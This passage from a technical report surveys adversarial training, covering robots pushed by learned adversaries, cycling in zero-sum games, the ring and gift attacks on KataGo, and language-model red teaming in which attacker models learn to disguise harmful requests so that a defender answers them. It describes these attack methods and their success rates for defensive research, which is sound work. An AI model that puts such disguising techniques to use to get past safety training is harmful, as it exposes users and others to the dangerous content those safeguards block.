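A sampler can also be a reinforcement learner, rewarded whenever the agent does badly. Corso and Kochenderfer trained such a learner against systems that stayed fixed during each search. In adversarial training, the agent learns in the same run, so each learner keeps changing the problem the other has to solve.

### An opponent that pushes robots

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushes them. At every time step, both learners observe the robot's state. The agent moves the joints, and the adversary applies forces at points that the researchers chose, such as the feet. If the agent earns a reward of $r$, the adversary earns $-r$, which makes this a zero-sum game. With $\mu$ for the agent's policy and $\nu$ for the adversary's, the objective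 is

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action in state $s_t$ and $b_t$ is the adversary's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither learner can do better by changing its own policy alone.

The method, RARL for short, trains the two in turn:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and update the agent for a set number of rounds.
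2. Hold the agent fixed and update the adversary for a set number of rounds.
3. Go back to step 1.

In the terms used so far, the context is the whole sequence of forces in an episode, and the proposal is the adversary's policy. The proposal becomes outdated during step 1 because the adversary keeps pushing where an earlier agent was weak.

Importance weights would not help here. The original environment contains no pushes, so every pushed episode has probability zero there and would get a weight of zero. Instead, the agent trains for the worst forces the adversary can find. Pinto and colleagues compare this with CVaR, where a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller tail. The comparison is only an analogy, since a given maximum force doesn't correspond to any particular fraction of ordinary episodes.

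"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" tests RARL on five tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and moving a half cheetah, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each method was used to train 50 policies per task from different starting points. The best RARL walker scored 5,854, against 5,418 for the best one trained without an adversary, and the best cheetah scored 5,444 against 5,093. Both methods reached 1,000 on the pole, and the best RARL policy was slightly worse on the swimmer and the hopper. Averaged over all 50 runs, RARL did better on all four moving robots, even with no pushes at test time, so some of its benefit came from having fewer bad runs.

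RARL agents also coped better with changes in mass and friction, and with new adversaries trained against the finished agents. Some of the learned attacks were subtle. For example, when the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling.

These results show that training against an adversary can help, but not how much of the benefit came from updating the adversary. Pinto and colleagues argue that an agent could overfit to a fixed adversary, which is plausible, but they compared RARL only with training without an adversary. Random forces, or an adversary frozen halfway through training, might have given some of the same benefit.

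### Why two learners can circle

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose a robot has to brace against a push from the left or the right. It scores 1 if it braces on the correct side and −1 if it doesn't. If it braces left with probability $x$ and the push comes from the left with probability $y$, its expected score is

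$$u(x,y) = (2x-1)(2y-1)$$

At the only equilibrium, both probabilities are 50%. Now let both learners take a gradient step at the same moment, the agent to raise $u$ and the adversary to lower it. With a step size of 0.25, the updates are simply

$$x \leftarrow x + (y - \tfrac12), \qquad y \leftarrow y - (x - \tfrac12)$$

where both right-hand sides use the old values. Starting slightly off the equilibrium gives:

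| Step | Agent braces left | Push comes from left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 45% | 45% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | 50% | 70% |
| 7 | 70% | 70% |
| 8 | 90% | 50% |

The agent leans left, so the adversary pushes more from the right. The agent then leans right, and the adversary goes back to pushing more from the left. After eight steps, they have circled the equilibrium once and are 16 times as far from it as at the start.

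Smaller steps slow the drift but don't bring the learners any closer to the equilibrium. If we scale both changes by a factor $\eta$, each step multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.01$, a full circle takes about 630 steps and ends only 3% further out.

Taking turns removes the outward drift in this game but not the circling. If the adversary responds to the agent's new value of $x$ in the example, the pair returns to its starting point every six steps. If each learner trains fully during its turn, as RARL allows, they jump between extremes. The agent learns to always brace left, the adversary then learns to always push from the right, the agent then learns to always brace right, and so on.

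Unlike in the two-hazard example, this cycling doesn't require forgetting. It happens because bracing more on one side means bracing less on the other.

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a family of learning rules called "follow the regularized leader", which includes versions of gradient descent and of the multiplicative weights rule. A learner in this family favours the strategies that would have done best so far, with a penalty that smooths its choice. They analysed two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of actions, in continuous time, which is the limit of very small steps. They proved that if the game has an equilibrium where both players use all their actions, then from almost every starting point the players return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.

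The proof relies on the learning rule preserving volume in a suitable space of accumulated payoffs, so a region of starting points can't shrink to a single point. It also relies on a conserved quantity that keeps the paths bounded. In matching pennies with a quadratic penalty, this quantity corresponds to the distance from the equilibrium, as long as neither player plays one side with certainty.

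Under the same learning rules, the average strategies are guaranteed to approach an equilibrium over time, even though the strategies at any one moment keep moving. In the six-step cycle, for example, both averages are exactly 50%, but the agent alternates between leaning left and leaning right. A trainer normally deploys the last policy, which could come from any point on the cycle. To use the average strategy instead, the trainer would have to store many versions of the agent and choose one at random for each episode.

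Some zero-sum games don't cycle in this way. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that players gradually drop any action that no equilibrium uses. Suppose the robot could also crouch and score 0.5 against either push. Crouching would then be its only equilibrium strategy, so the robot would settle on it. Whether training goes in cycles therefore depends partly on whether the agent can learn one behaviour that handles all the hazards.

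Real robots' strategies are far more complicated than these. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the recurrence result to a large class of games with curved payoffs, which are closer to games between neural networks. It also cites earlier proofs that learners taking discrete steps drift away from the equilibrium, as happens in the table.

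### Taking turns can make a controller unstable

Even when the equilibrium doesn't require any random choices, alternating training can fail. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and both players' actions, and the costs are quadratic. In their one-dimensional example, the state $z$ changes according to

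$$z_{t+1} = 2.7\,z_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t$$

The agent chooses $u_t = -Kz_t$ to lower the total cost, and the adversary chooses $w_t = -Lz_t$ to raise it. Each step costs $z_t^2 + u_t^2 - 2.0736\,w_t^2$, where the last term charges the adversary for using force. Substituting the actions gives

$$z_{t+1} = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)\,z_t$$

The system is stable if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1.

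Training that starts at $K = -4.6$ breaks down before the agent gets its turn, even though the factor with no adversary is a safe-looking 0.63. As the adversary improves against this agent, $L$ keeps rising. When $L$ approaches 2.47, the factor approaches 1 and the total cost goes to infinity, so the adversary has no finite best response.

A better starting agent can also fail. At $K = -6.6$, the adversary does have a best response, $L = -2.56$, and the system stays stable. If the adversary is then held fixed while the agent improves, the agent can bring the factor up to 1 by raising $K$ to about −2.92. There, each unit of $z^2$ adds a penalty of about 9.6 for the agent and about 13.6 for the adversary. The agent therefore gains from letting the state grow, and its best strategy against the fixed adversary is to make the system unstable.

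These are cases of divergence, not cycling. To prevent it, Zhang and colleagues first require the starting agent to be robustly stable, roughly meaning that it can keep the system stable even against the worst disturbance. In the example, this condition comes down to

$$\frac{0.15\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1.44\,\left(1-|2.7+0.45K|\right)} < 1$$

The left-hand side measures how strongly the system amplifies disturbances. It is 1.33 at $K = -4.6$, 0.95 at $K = -6.6$ and 0.75 at the equilibrium, where $K = -5.50$. If a starting agent fails the test, the trainer can first adjust it to lower this number. Zhang and colleagues did this for the agent that began at $K = -4.6$, then alternated single updates of the agent and the adversary and reached the equilibrium quickly.

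The second part of the remedy is to find the adversary's best response before each step of the agent. If the agent starts out robustly stable and the step size is small enough, it provably stays robustly stable and converges to the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. Simpler schedules also worked in many simulations, but they sometimes failed, even from a robustly stable start, when the adversary took several steps without reaching its best response.

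The theorem doesn't cover RARL's robots, because their dynamics aren't linear. Their costs can't become infinite, since forces are limited and episodes have a fixed length. But a robot can fall so early in every episode that it gets little useful practice.

### Faster, weaker and more numerous adversaries

Matching pennies shows why a fully trained adversary can help. Suppose the agent changes its probability of choosing left by one percentage point at a time, and the adversary switches to its best response after every step. When the agent chooses left more than half the time, the adversary's best response makes right the better choice, so the agent moves back towards 50%. It then stays within a percentage point of the equilibrium, although the adversary keeps jumping between extremes. Making the adversary only a few times faster than the agent isn't enough. With simultaneous gradient steps,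 different step sizes turn the circle into an ellipse, but the learners still spiral outwards.

The theory behind CeSoR likewise assumes that the sampler learns faster than the policy. In deep reinforcement learning, however, a fast adversary can do harm. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes how RARL's adversary can converge before the agent does, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* similarly notes that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful attack is easier to learn than a stable policy. This is consistent with the linear-quadratic results, because a fast adversary is useful if the agent can already withstand it, and an untrained agent usually can't.

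One answer is to start with a weak adversary. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, did this by controlling how rationally the adversary acts. In their method, QARL, the adversary chooses action $b$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\nu(b \mid s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{J(s,b)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $J(s,b)$ is the agent's expected return after that action. The temperature $\alpha$ here has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ in CVaR. At a high temperature, the adversary acts almost at random. As the temperature falls towards zero, it concentrates on the most damaging actions.

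QARL draws temperatures from a distribution and gradually moves this distribution towards zero, which makes the adversary stronger. Each move must keep the agent's expected performance above a set threshold and can't change the distribution too much, so the adversary gets stronger only as fast as the agent can handle.

In matching pennies, a positive temperature also dampens the cycling, because it pulls the adversary back towards 50%. Close to the equilibrium, play spirals inward instead of outward if the temperature is higher than $\eta$. But QARL reduces the temperature to zero by the end of training, so cycling could still occur when the adversary is strongest.

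Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 simulated control problems. They measured performance by training a new adversary against the finished agent, and robustness by varying conditions such as mass and friction with no adversary present. Compared with SAC, the same basic learning algorithm trained without an adversary, QARL improved performance by 4.2% and robustness by 48.7%, while RARL lowered performance by 5.7% and raised robustness by 10.1%.

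A version that gradually raised the adversary's maximum force, with a similar automatic schedule, did much worse than QARL, lowering performance by 14.7% and robustness by 3.3%, so starting with an easy opponent isn't enough. In a maze with strong wind, a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground while it moved the others. It could reach the goal in winds four times as strong as those in training, while RARL settled on a poor policy.

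*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) addressed a different weakness. A single adversary might always push from the north in a given situation, so the agent can just lean north. Adding random noise to the push doesn't help much, because a push that varies around zero mostly cancels out, and the agent never learns that a strong, lasting push could come from either side.

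They therefore trained several adversaries at once, chose one at random for each episode, and updated it only on the episodes it took part in. The adversaries started from different random parameters, and nothing else forced them to differ. The total amount of training was the same regardless of the number of adversaries.

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues ran trained agents against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while agents trained with three held up against all of them. The table gives rewards in tests with altered friction, averaged over ten runs per method.

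| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population helped a lot on the hopper, somewhat on the cheetah and hardly at all on the ant. On the hopper, test results improved as adversaries were added, up to three, and then generally declined, perhaps because each adversary got less practice. In a separate set of hopper tests, agents trained against a single adversary scored slightly lower than agents trained without one, at 1,094 against 1,182. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL did better on its hopper because Pinto and colleagues had chosen the points of attack by hand.

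Simply randomising mass and friction did better than training against any population of adversaries on the hopper and the ant, though it had the advantage of training on the kind of variation used in the tests. On the cheetah, it did far worse than training without any disturbance. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the agent had concentrated on low-friction conditions, where it could get more reward, and performed worse in other conditions as a result.

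They say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. A population may help because it can represent a mixture, such as wind from either side, that one adversary with a simple policy can't. This seems more likely than that populations stop the cycling. In matching pennies, if several adversaries follow the same gradient, their average moves exactly as a single adversary would until one of them reaches an extreme, so the agent still circles.

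It isn't clear whether any of these robots cycled. Pinto and colleagues plotted average rewards during training, which can hide cycling. Vinitsky and colleagues used finished agents in their swap tests. A direct test would be to save the agent and the adversary at regular intervals and run every saved agent against every saved adversary. Cycling would show up as repeated losses and recoveries against the same saved opponents.

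### A bandit that reweights training examples

The guarantees are stronger if the opponent chooses from a fixed list. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to supervised learning with an algorithm called AdaCVaR. A sampler chooses which of $N$ training examples the model sees. The aim is to reduce the CVaR of the losses, here the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples.

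CVaR is the highest average loss that an adversarial sampler can achieve if no example gets more than $1/\alpha$ times its original probability. With 1,000 equally likely examples and $\alpha = 1\%$, no example can take more than 10% of the draws, so the sampler can't put all its draws on one example. It maximizes the average loss by drawing evenly from the ten examples with the highest losses.

AdaCVaR keeps a weight $v_i$ for each example, all equal at the start. One round goes like this:

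1. Turn the weights into probabilities $q_i$ that respect the limit, and draw an example.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step on the model, without an importance weight.
3. Measure the model's loss $L_i$ on that example and raise the example's weight: $v_i \leftarrow v_i\, e^{\eta L_i/q_i}$.

This is a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly between options when the learner observes only the result of each choice. Dividing by $q_i$ corrects for how rarely the sampler draws some examples. An example drawn half as often counts twice as much per draw, so on average the logarithm of each example's weight grows in proportion to that example's loss.

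To keep the limit, the sampler treats the problem as choosing a set of $k = \alpha N$ examples, where sets with larger weights are more likely. It calculates the probabilities from the weights of the individual examples, because there are too many possible sets to track. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), which re-implements AdaCVaR, uses a batch version that draws a set of $k$ examples and then picks a small batch from it at random.

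The guarantee is about regret, the difference between the total loss that the best fixed distribution would have collected and the total loss that the sampler did collect. For losses between 0 and 1, Curi and colleagues show that the sampler's expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{T N \log N}$$

Divided by $T$, this goes to zero. It holds for any sequence of losses, so the model can change as fast as it likes.

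The model's side needs a stronger assumption, which is that the learner can find a nearly optimal model for any weighting of the examples, to within an error $\varepsilon$. Nobody can guarantee this for neural networks in general, so Curi and colleagues rely on the practical success of gradient descent. Adding the two regrets shows that, averaged over training, the pair is within $\sqrt{N\log N/T} + \varepsilon$ of equilibrium, up to a constant factor. As with the cycling results, the guarantee is about averages, so the formal algorithm returns a model from a randomly chosen round, not the last one.

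Low regret also doesn't mean that the sampler tracks the failures closely, because regret compares it only with the best fixed distribution. The weights add up losses over the whole of training, so old failures still affect sampling long after the learner has fixed them. Suppose A has a loss of 0.9 for the first 1,000 rounds and 0.01 afterwards, while B's loss is always 0.1. On average, B's weight would need almost 8,900 more rounds to catch up with A's. A cross-entropy sampler, which refits to the latest batch, could switch to B after one batch if that batch contained failures on B.

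### What carries over to a cross-entropy sampler

The number of examples appears in AdaCVaR's bound because the sampler has to learn about each one separately. A cross-entropy sampler usually faces far more contexts than AdaCVaR has examples. In CeSoR's driving game, the lead car makes 20 choices from five actions, which gives about $10^{14}$ possible contexts. The bound would become useful only after more than $10^{15}$ episodes, but CeSoR's agent trained on about 200,000. A continuous context, such as a road angle, has infinitely many possible values, so the bound guarantees nothing.

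A cross-entropy sampler avoids this problem by assuming a simple family of proposals, so that one episode provides information about many contexts, but the family may fit the failure region badly. A trainer could instead divide the contexts into, say, 100 groups and run a bandit over the groups. This would make the sampler's regret bound useful again, but the sampler would receive only the average loss in each group, which could hide a small pocket of failures.

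The limit on probabilities is easier to borrow. For contexts that aren't equally likely, CVaR allows at most

$$q(c) \le \frac{p(c)}{\alpha}$$

In the two-hazard example, each hazard occurs in 1% of episodes, so with $\alpha = 2\%$ neither could make up more than half of the draws. If both hazards gave worse returns than harmless episodes, the ideal sampler would always divide its draws equally between them, whichever one currently caused more crashes. CeSoR's refit doesn't limit each hazard's share, so it can abandon B and then depends on reference samples to find it again.

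The theory of adversarial games applies only partly to a cross-entropy sampler, because of importance weights. RARL and AdaCVaR deliberately omit these weights when training the learner, because both methods target bad cases instead of the average. The learner's objective therefore changes with the sampler, which can make the learner cycle through the same policies.

Exact importance weights prevent the sampler's choices from changing the agent's expected gradient. Suppose pushes from the left and right are equally common in the original environment, but the sampler draws 70% from the left. After weighting, each side still counts for half of the expected gradient, so the extra pushes from the left don't train the agent to lean left. This holds for any sampling proportions that give both sides some probability.

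CeSoR clips its weights, so it falls somewhere in between. RoML's policy step is unweighted, so its sampler has the same kind of influence over the agent as an adversary.

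## Repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go programs and language models

Training an agent against an adversary removes the failures that adversary can cause. Finding the remaining failures requires training another adversary against the improved agent. Go suits this kind of test because a loss is easy to recognise and the best programs play far better than any human.

### Repairing a known weakness

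KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. It chooses each move with a neural network and a search, and the user sets the size of the search in "visits". About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

In 2023, Tony Wang and others published an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. A human can easily prevent this by capturing the small group first. In this report's terms, the context is how the opponent plays, and positions with these rings are a failure region that self-play had not corrected.

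KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from ring positions, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training two adversaries against the December 2023 version of KataGo. One used a variant of the ring attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other used a new "gift" attack and won 91% at 512 visits. In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

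The developer added positions from both attacks to the training games. Against the version from May 2024, the first adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the second's from 91% to 0%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary against the May version, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

This weakness probably existed before the repair. The new adversary also beat older versions of KataGo, and at 65,536 visits it won 35% of games against the December version, compared with 27% for the adversary built for that version. The developer also found that older networks misjudged the gift positions. So each repair seems to have removed one weakness and left others that nobody had found yet.

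### Nine rounds against successive adversaries

Tseng and colleagues then tried a more systematic defence. They started from a KataGo network without any such repairs and the original ring adversary, and repeated two steps:

1. Freeze the adversary and train the program until its win rate levels off. In 18% of the training games it faces the adversary, and in the rest it plays itself.
2. Freeze the program and train the adversary against it, at increasing search budgets, until it wins most games or reaches a limit on computation.

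The self-play games, like reference samples, are meant to preserve ordinary skill while the program practises against the attack. They only partly succeeded. At 4,096 visits, the original network won 66% of its games against the program from the ninth round.

The nine defence steps took 282 GPU-days in total (one GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), while the nine attack steps took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the first round, the program's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 didn't make it reliable. Much like an agent with a stale proposal, it kept training against an adversary from which it had little left to learn.

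Tseng and colleagues also tested directly for cycling, which the robot experiments did not, by running every saved program against every saved adversary. With at least 16 visits, each program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and each adversary beat the earlier programs. The results showed no sign of programs losing again to attacks they had learned to beat. One likely reason is that all games from earlier rounds stayed in the program's training data, so it kept training on old attacks.

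### New adversaries against the final program

The ninth adversary, which no later program trained against, still won 42% of games against the final program at 65,536 visits. But it had been developed through the same sequence of rounds, and a separate attacker would not have seen the intermediate programs. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries directly against the final program, naming them "atari" and "stall" after features of their play. The atari adversary started from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet discovered the ring attack, and the stall adversary started from the finished version.

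The table shows the win rates of the newly trained adversaries. The last column compares the total compute used to train each adversary, including the network it started from, with the compute used to train the program.

| Program | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's share of program's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring variant | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
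| After nine rounds | Ninth in the sequence | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Stall | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The 5% figure for the atari adversary makes the defence look worse than it was, because most of the program's compute went into learning to play Go. The repairs, including the adversaries they needed, took about 6,600 GPU-days. The atari adversary used 1,401, about a fifth as much.

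The nine rounds made the program harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary had won 97% of games against the undefended network, while neither of the two separate adversaries won more than 5% against the defended one. Their training had also stopped making progress. At lower search budgets, though, the atari adversary got good results sooner than the original adversary had against the undefended network.

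All four adversaries in the table capture rings, but they differ in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, counts the atari attack as a new strategy because of the unusual connections within its ring, but the outcome is the same. Tseng and colleagues think a person who knew how to beat one of the nine-round attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The program seems to have learned a separate answer to each variant, so the number of variants affects its defence more than it would a person's.

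Changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, an architecture that combines information from across the board more directly than KataGo's. A retrained ring adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a hybrid of the two architectures that lost to the original ring adversary significantly less often. But that adversary had learned to beat KataGo, so the result is little evidence of how the hybrid would do against an adversary trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable to some ring positions.

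### One language model in both roles

Language model developers face a similar problem. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, and then someone finds a wording that gets past the training. Looking for such wordings is called red teaming, and a second language model can do it automatically.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used a single model as both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts from 26,000 short requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. One step of training goes like this:

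1. The model, in the attacker's role, rewrites a request. It disguises a harmful one, or makes a harmless one look suspicious.
2. The same model, in the defender's role, answers the rewritten request. Neither role sees the other's reasoning.
3. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
4. Both roles receive rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the shared model.

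The defender gains a reward for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one, and the attacker's reward is the opposite. They also compete over refusals. The defender should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and the attacker wins if it gets the defender to refuse a harmless request. Without the competition over refusals, the defender could win every time by refusing everything. The attacker also loses reward if its rewriting makes a harmful request harmless or a harmless request harmful.

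Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified, zero-sum version of this game, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt at equilibrium. A defender that always refuses scores zero, so the defender's score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If some prompt produced a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to it, and the pair wouldn't be at equilibrium. "Safe" here means that the judge approves, so the result depends on the judge's accuracy. The result also applies only if training reaches the equilibrium, and two learners can circle an equilibrium indefinitely without reaching it.

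### Fixed opponents compared with learning ones

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and a defender against a fixed set of attacks, to see what a changing opponent contributed.

The attacker with a fixed target became repetitive. By the end, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic, even though it started from varied requests. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against the fixed target. The self-play attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a measure based on the meaning of the text. A winning tactic keeps earning reward while the target stays the same, so the attacker keeps using it. In self-play, the defender learns to resist the tactic and the reward for it disappears.

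The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect against them, but it did worse on new ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the experiments. The first four rows give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. The last row measures conversational quality, so higher is better. "Chat data" means ordinary conversations, which Liu and colleagues mixed into training to protect that quality.

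| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play | Fixed attacks with chat data | Self-play with chat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 51.4 | 27.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| DAN | 21.7 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 36.9 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 35.5 | 38.1 |

Self-play did better than the fixed attacks on all four attack tests without the chat data, and on three of the four with it. The last two columns give the most useful comparison, because without chat data both methods made the model much worse at conversation. Self-play still has an advantage in those columns, but a smaller one. Self-play without chat data also used about 50% more training samples than the fixed attacks, which may account for some of its lead.

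### Retraining the target so that the attacker moves on

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) changed the target only occasionally, whereas self-play changes it after every batch. Its attacker used GFlowNets, a training method that aims to produce many kinds of successful prompt instead of the single best one. The attacker still settled on a few easy categories when the target was fixed.

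Active Attacks periodically stops the attacker and trains the target to refuse all the successful prompts found so far. Those prompts then earn the attacker little or no reward. It also resets the attacker to its original state and deletes its stored experience, so that the attacker doesn't keep returning to variations of its old attacks. At the end, it trains the final target on the prompts from every round, which guards against forgetting in the same way as the old games in KataGo's training data.

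Yun and colleagues tested each approach's attacks against a model trained on the other's prompts. Attacks from the ordinary GFlowNet attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against the model trained on prompts from Active Attacks, while Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model trained on the GFlowNet attacker's prompts. The retraining added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or roughly 6%, to a run of about 22 and a half hours.

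They also noticed that prompts could be far apart in meaning, by a common measure of diversity, and still nearly all belong to one category of harm, so they counted categories as well. This is a reason to give more weight to the number of tactics in the self-play experiment than to the 17.8%.

The diversity of attacks levelled off after five rounds. Yun and colleagues conclude that a few rounds are enough to cover the different kinds of attack. That may be true for their attacker, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, but a stronger one might have kept finding new kinds. In the Go experiments, several adversaries stopped improving against programs that a later adversary could beat.

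Updating both the attacker and the defender doesn't guarantee that attacks stay varied. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier finding that attacks became less varied during joint training. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), lists possible causes. One is that the attacker isn't rewarded for variety, so every update reinforces whichever attacks succeeded, and these may be a narrower set than the attacks it tried.

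### Rounds or simultaneous updates

Training in rounds gives the attacker time to find weaknesses in a fixed defender. This mattered in Go, where finding a new attack took far more computation than training the defender against it. If both sides had received equal training at the same time, the adversary might never have found the later variants. Rounds also make it possible to reset the attacker, as Yun and colleagues did. The disadvantage is that the defender spends part of each round training against attacks it can already handle.

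In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue for updating the attacker and defender simultaneously, because alternating updates are inefficient and can be unstable. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. They object to using one model as both attacker and defender because the two objectives can interfere with each other, and because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe.

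They also found that training was more stable when slightly older policies generated the training examples. Instead of the latest attacker and defender, they used versions built from moving averages of each model's recent parameters. So the latest opponent isn't always the best one to train against, although these averaged versions lag behind the latest models by much less than a full round.

In their main comparisons, Liu and colleagues and Yun and colleagues both compared their methods with training against a fixed opponent. The results show that the opponent should change, but not which schedule is better.

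Developers can also combine the two schedules. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model at the same time as a varied population of defenders, on a scale similar to some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors of the attacker on each production model since GPT-5.2, so attack and defence also proceeded in rounds from one product to the next.

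### What a fixed test set misses

Let $f_\theta(a)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ fails under attack $a$. A fixed test measures the average over a collection of attacks $D$, while an adaptive test looks for the attacker that does best against this particular model:

$$\text{fixed: } \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\left[f_\theta(a)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive: } \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \nu}\left[f_\theta(a)\right]$$

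Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of attackers that someone could train with a given amount of computation. Training on attacks like those in $D$ lowers the first number, but the second may hardly change. For KataGo in May 2024, a fixed test with the two old adversaries would have given failure rates of 3% and 0%, while the adaptive test gave 75%.

By this standard, the evidence for the language models is incomplete. Yun and colleagues report that their final models resisted 99.7% of attacks, but those attacks came from the methods in their comparison, not from attackers trained against the final models. Liu and colleagues used three methods that adapt their attacks to the finished model. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play reduced the success rate of one of them, PAIR, from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, a multi-turn method, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. They compared these results only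 with the original models, so it isn't clear how well a defender trained on fixed attacks would have done.

OpenAI's results look more like those in Go. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found working attacks against all the earlier models in the GPT-5 series, including those that had trained against its predecessors, and say that robustness "remains far from solved".

A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. If Tseng and colleagues had tested the final Go program at 4,096 visits with only the atari and stall adversaries, they would have measured a failure rate of about 5%. The ninth adversary in the sequence won 59% of games at the same setting. Some programs from the middle rounds had also looked robust because their own adversaries made little progress, but the ninth adversary beat all of them. An adaptive test therefore gives only a lower bound on how often an agent can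 be made to fail, and that bound depends on where the attacker started and how long it trained.

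## Retraining vehicles and robots as failures become rarer

A self-driving car or a walking robot usually fails because of traffic, rough ground or an awkwardly placed object, not because an opponent is searching for its weaknesses. Each round of training makes the remaining failures harder to find.

### Learning from near misses

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test track, calls this the "seesaw problem". In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), he describes how developers find a problem and train on simulated variations of it, and then another side of the same problem, or a new one, appears. Liu also worked on *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on getting past the point where more training stops helping.

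Liu and Feng had already explained why progress stalls: a safer car has fewer dangerous episodes to learn from. The 2026 method starts by asking which episodes are worth finding. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, extend the method to robots and give its ideal proposal. If the aim is to lower the failure probability $f_\theta(c)$, the proposal is

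$$q^*(c) \propto p(c)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta f_\theta(c)\rVert$$

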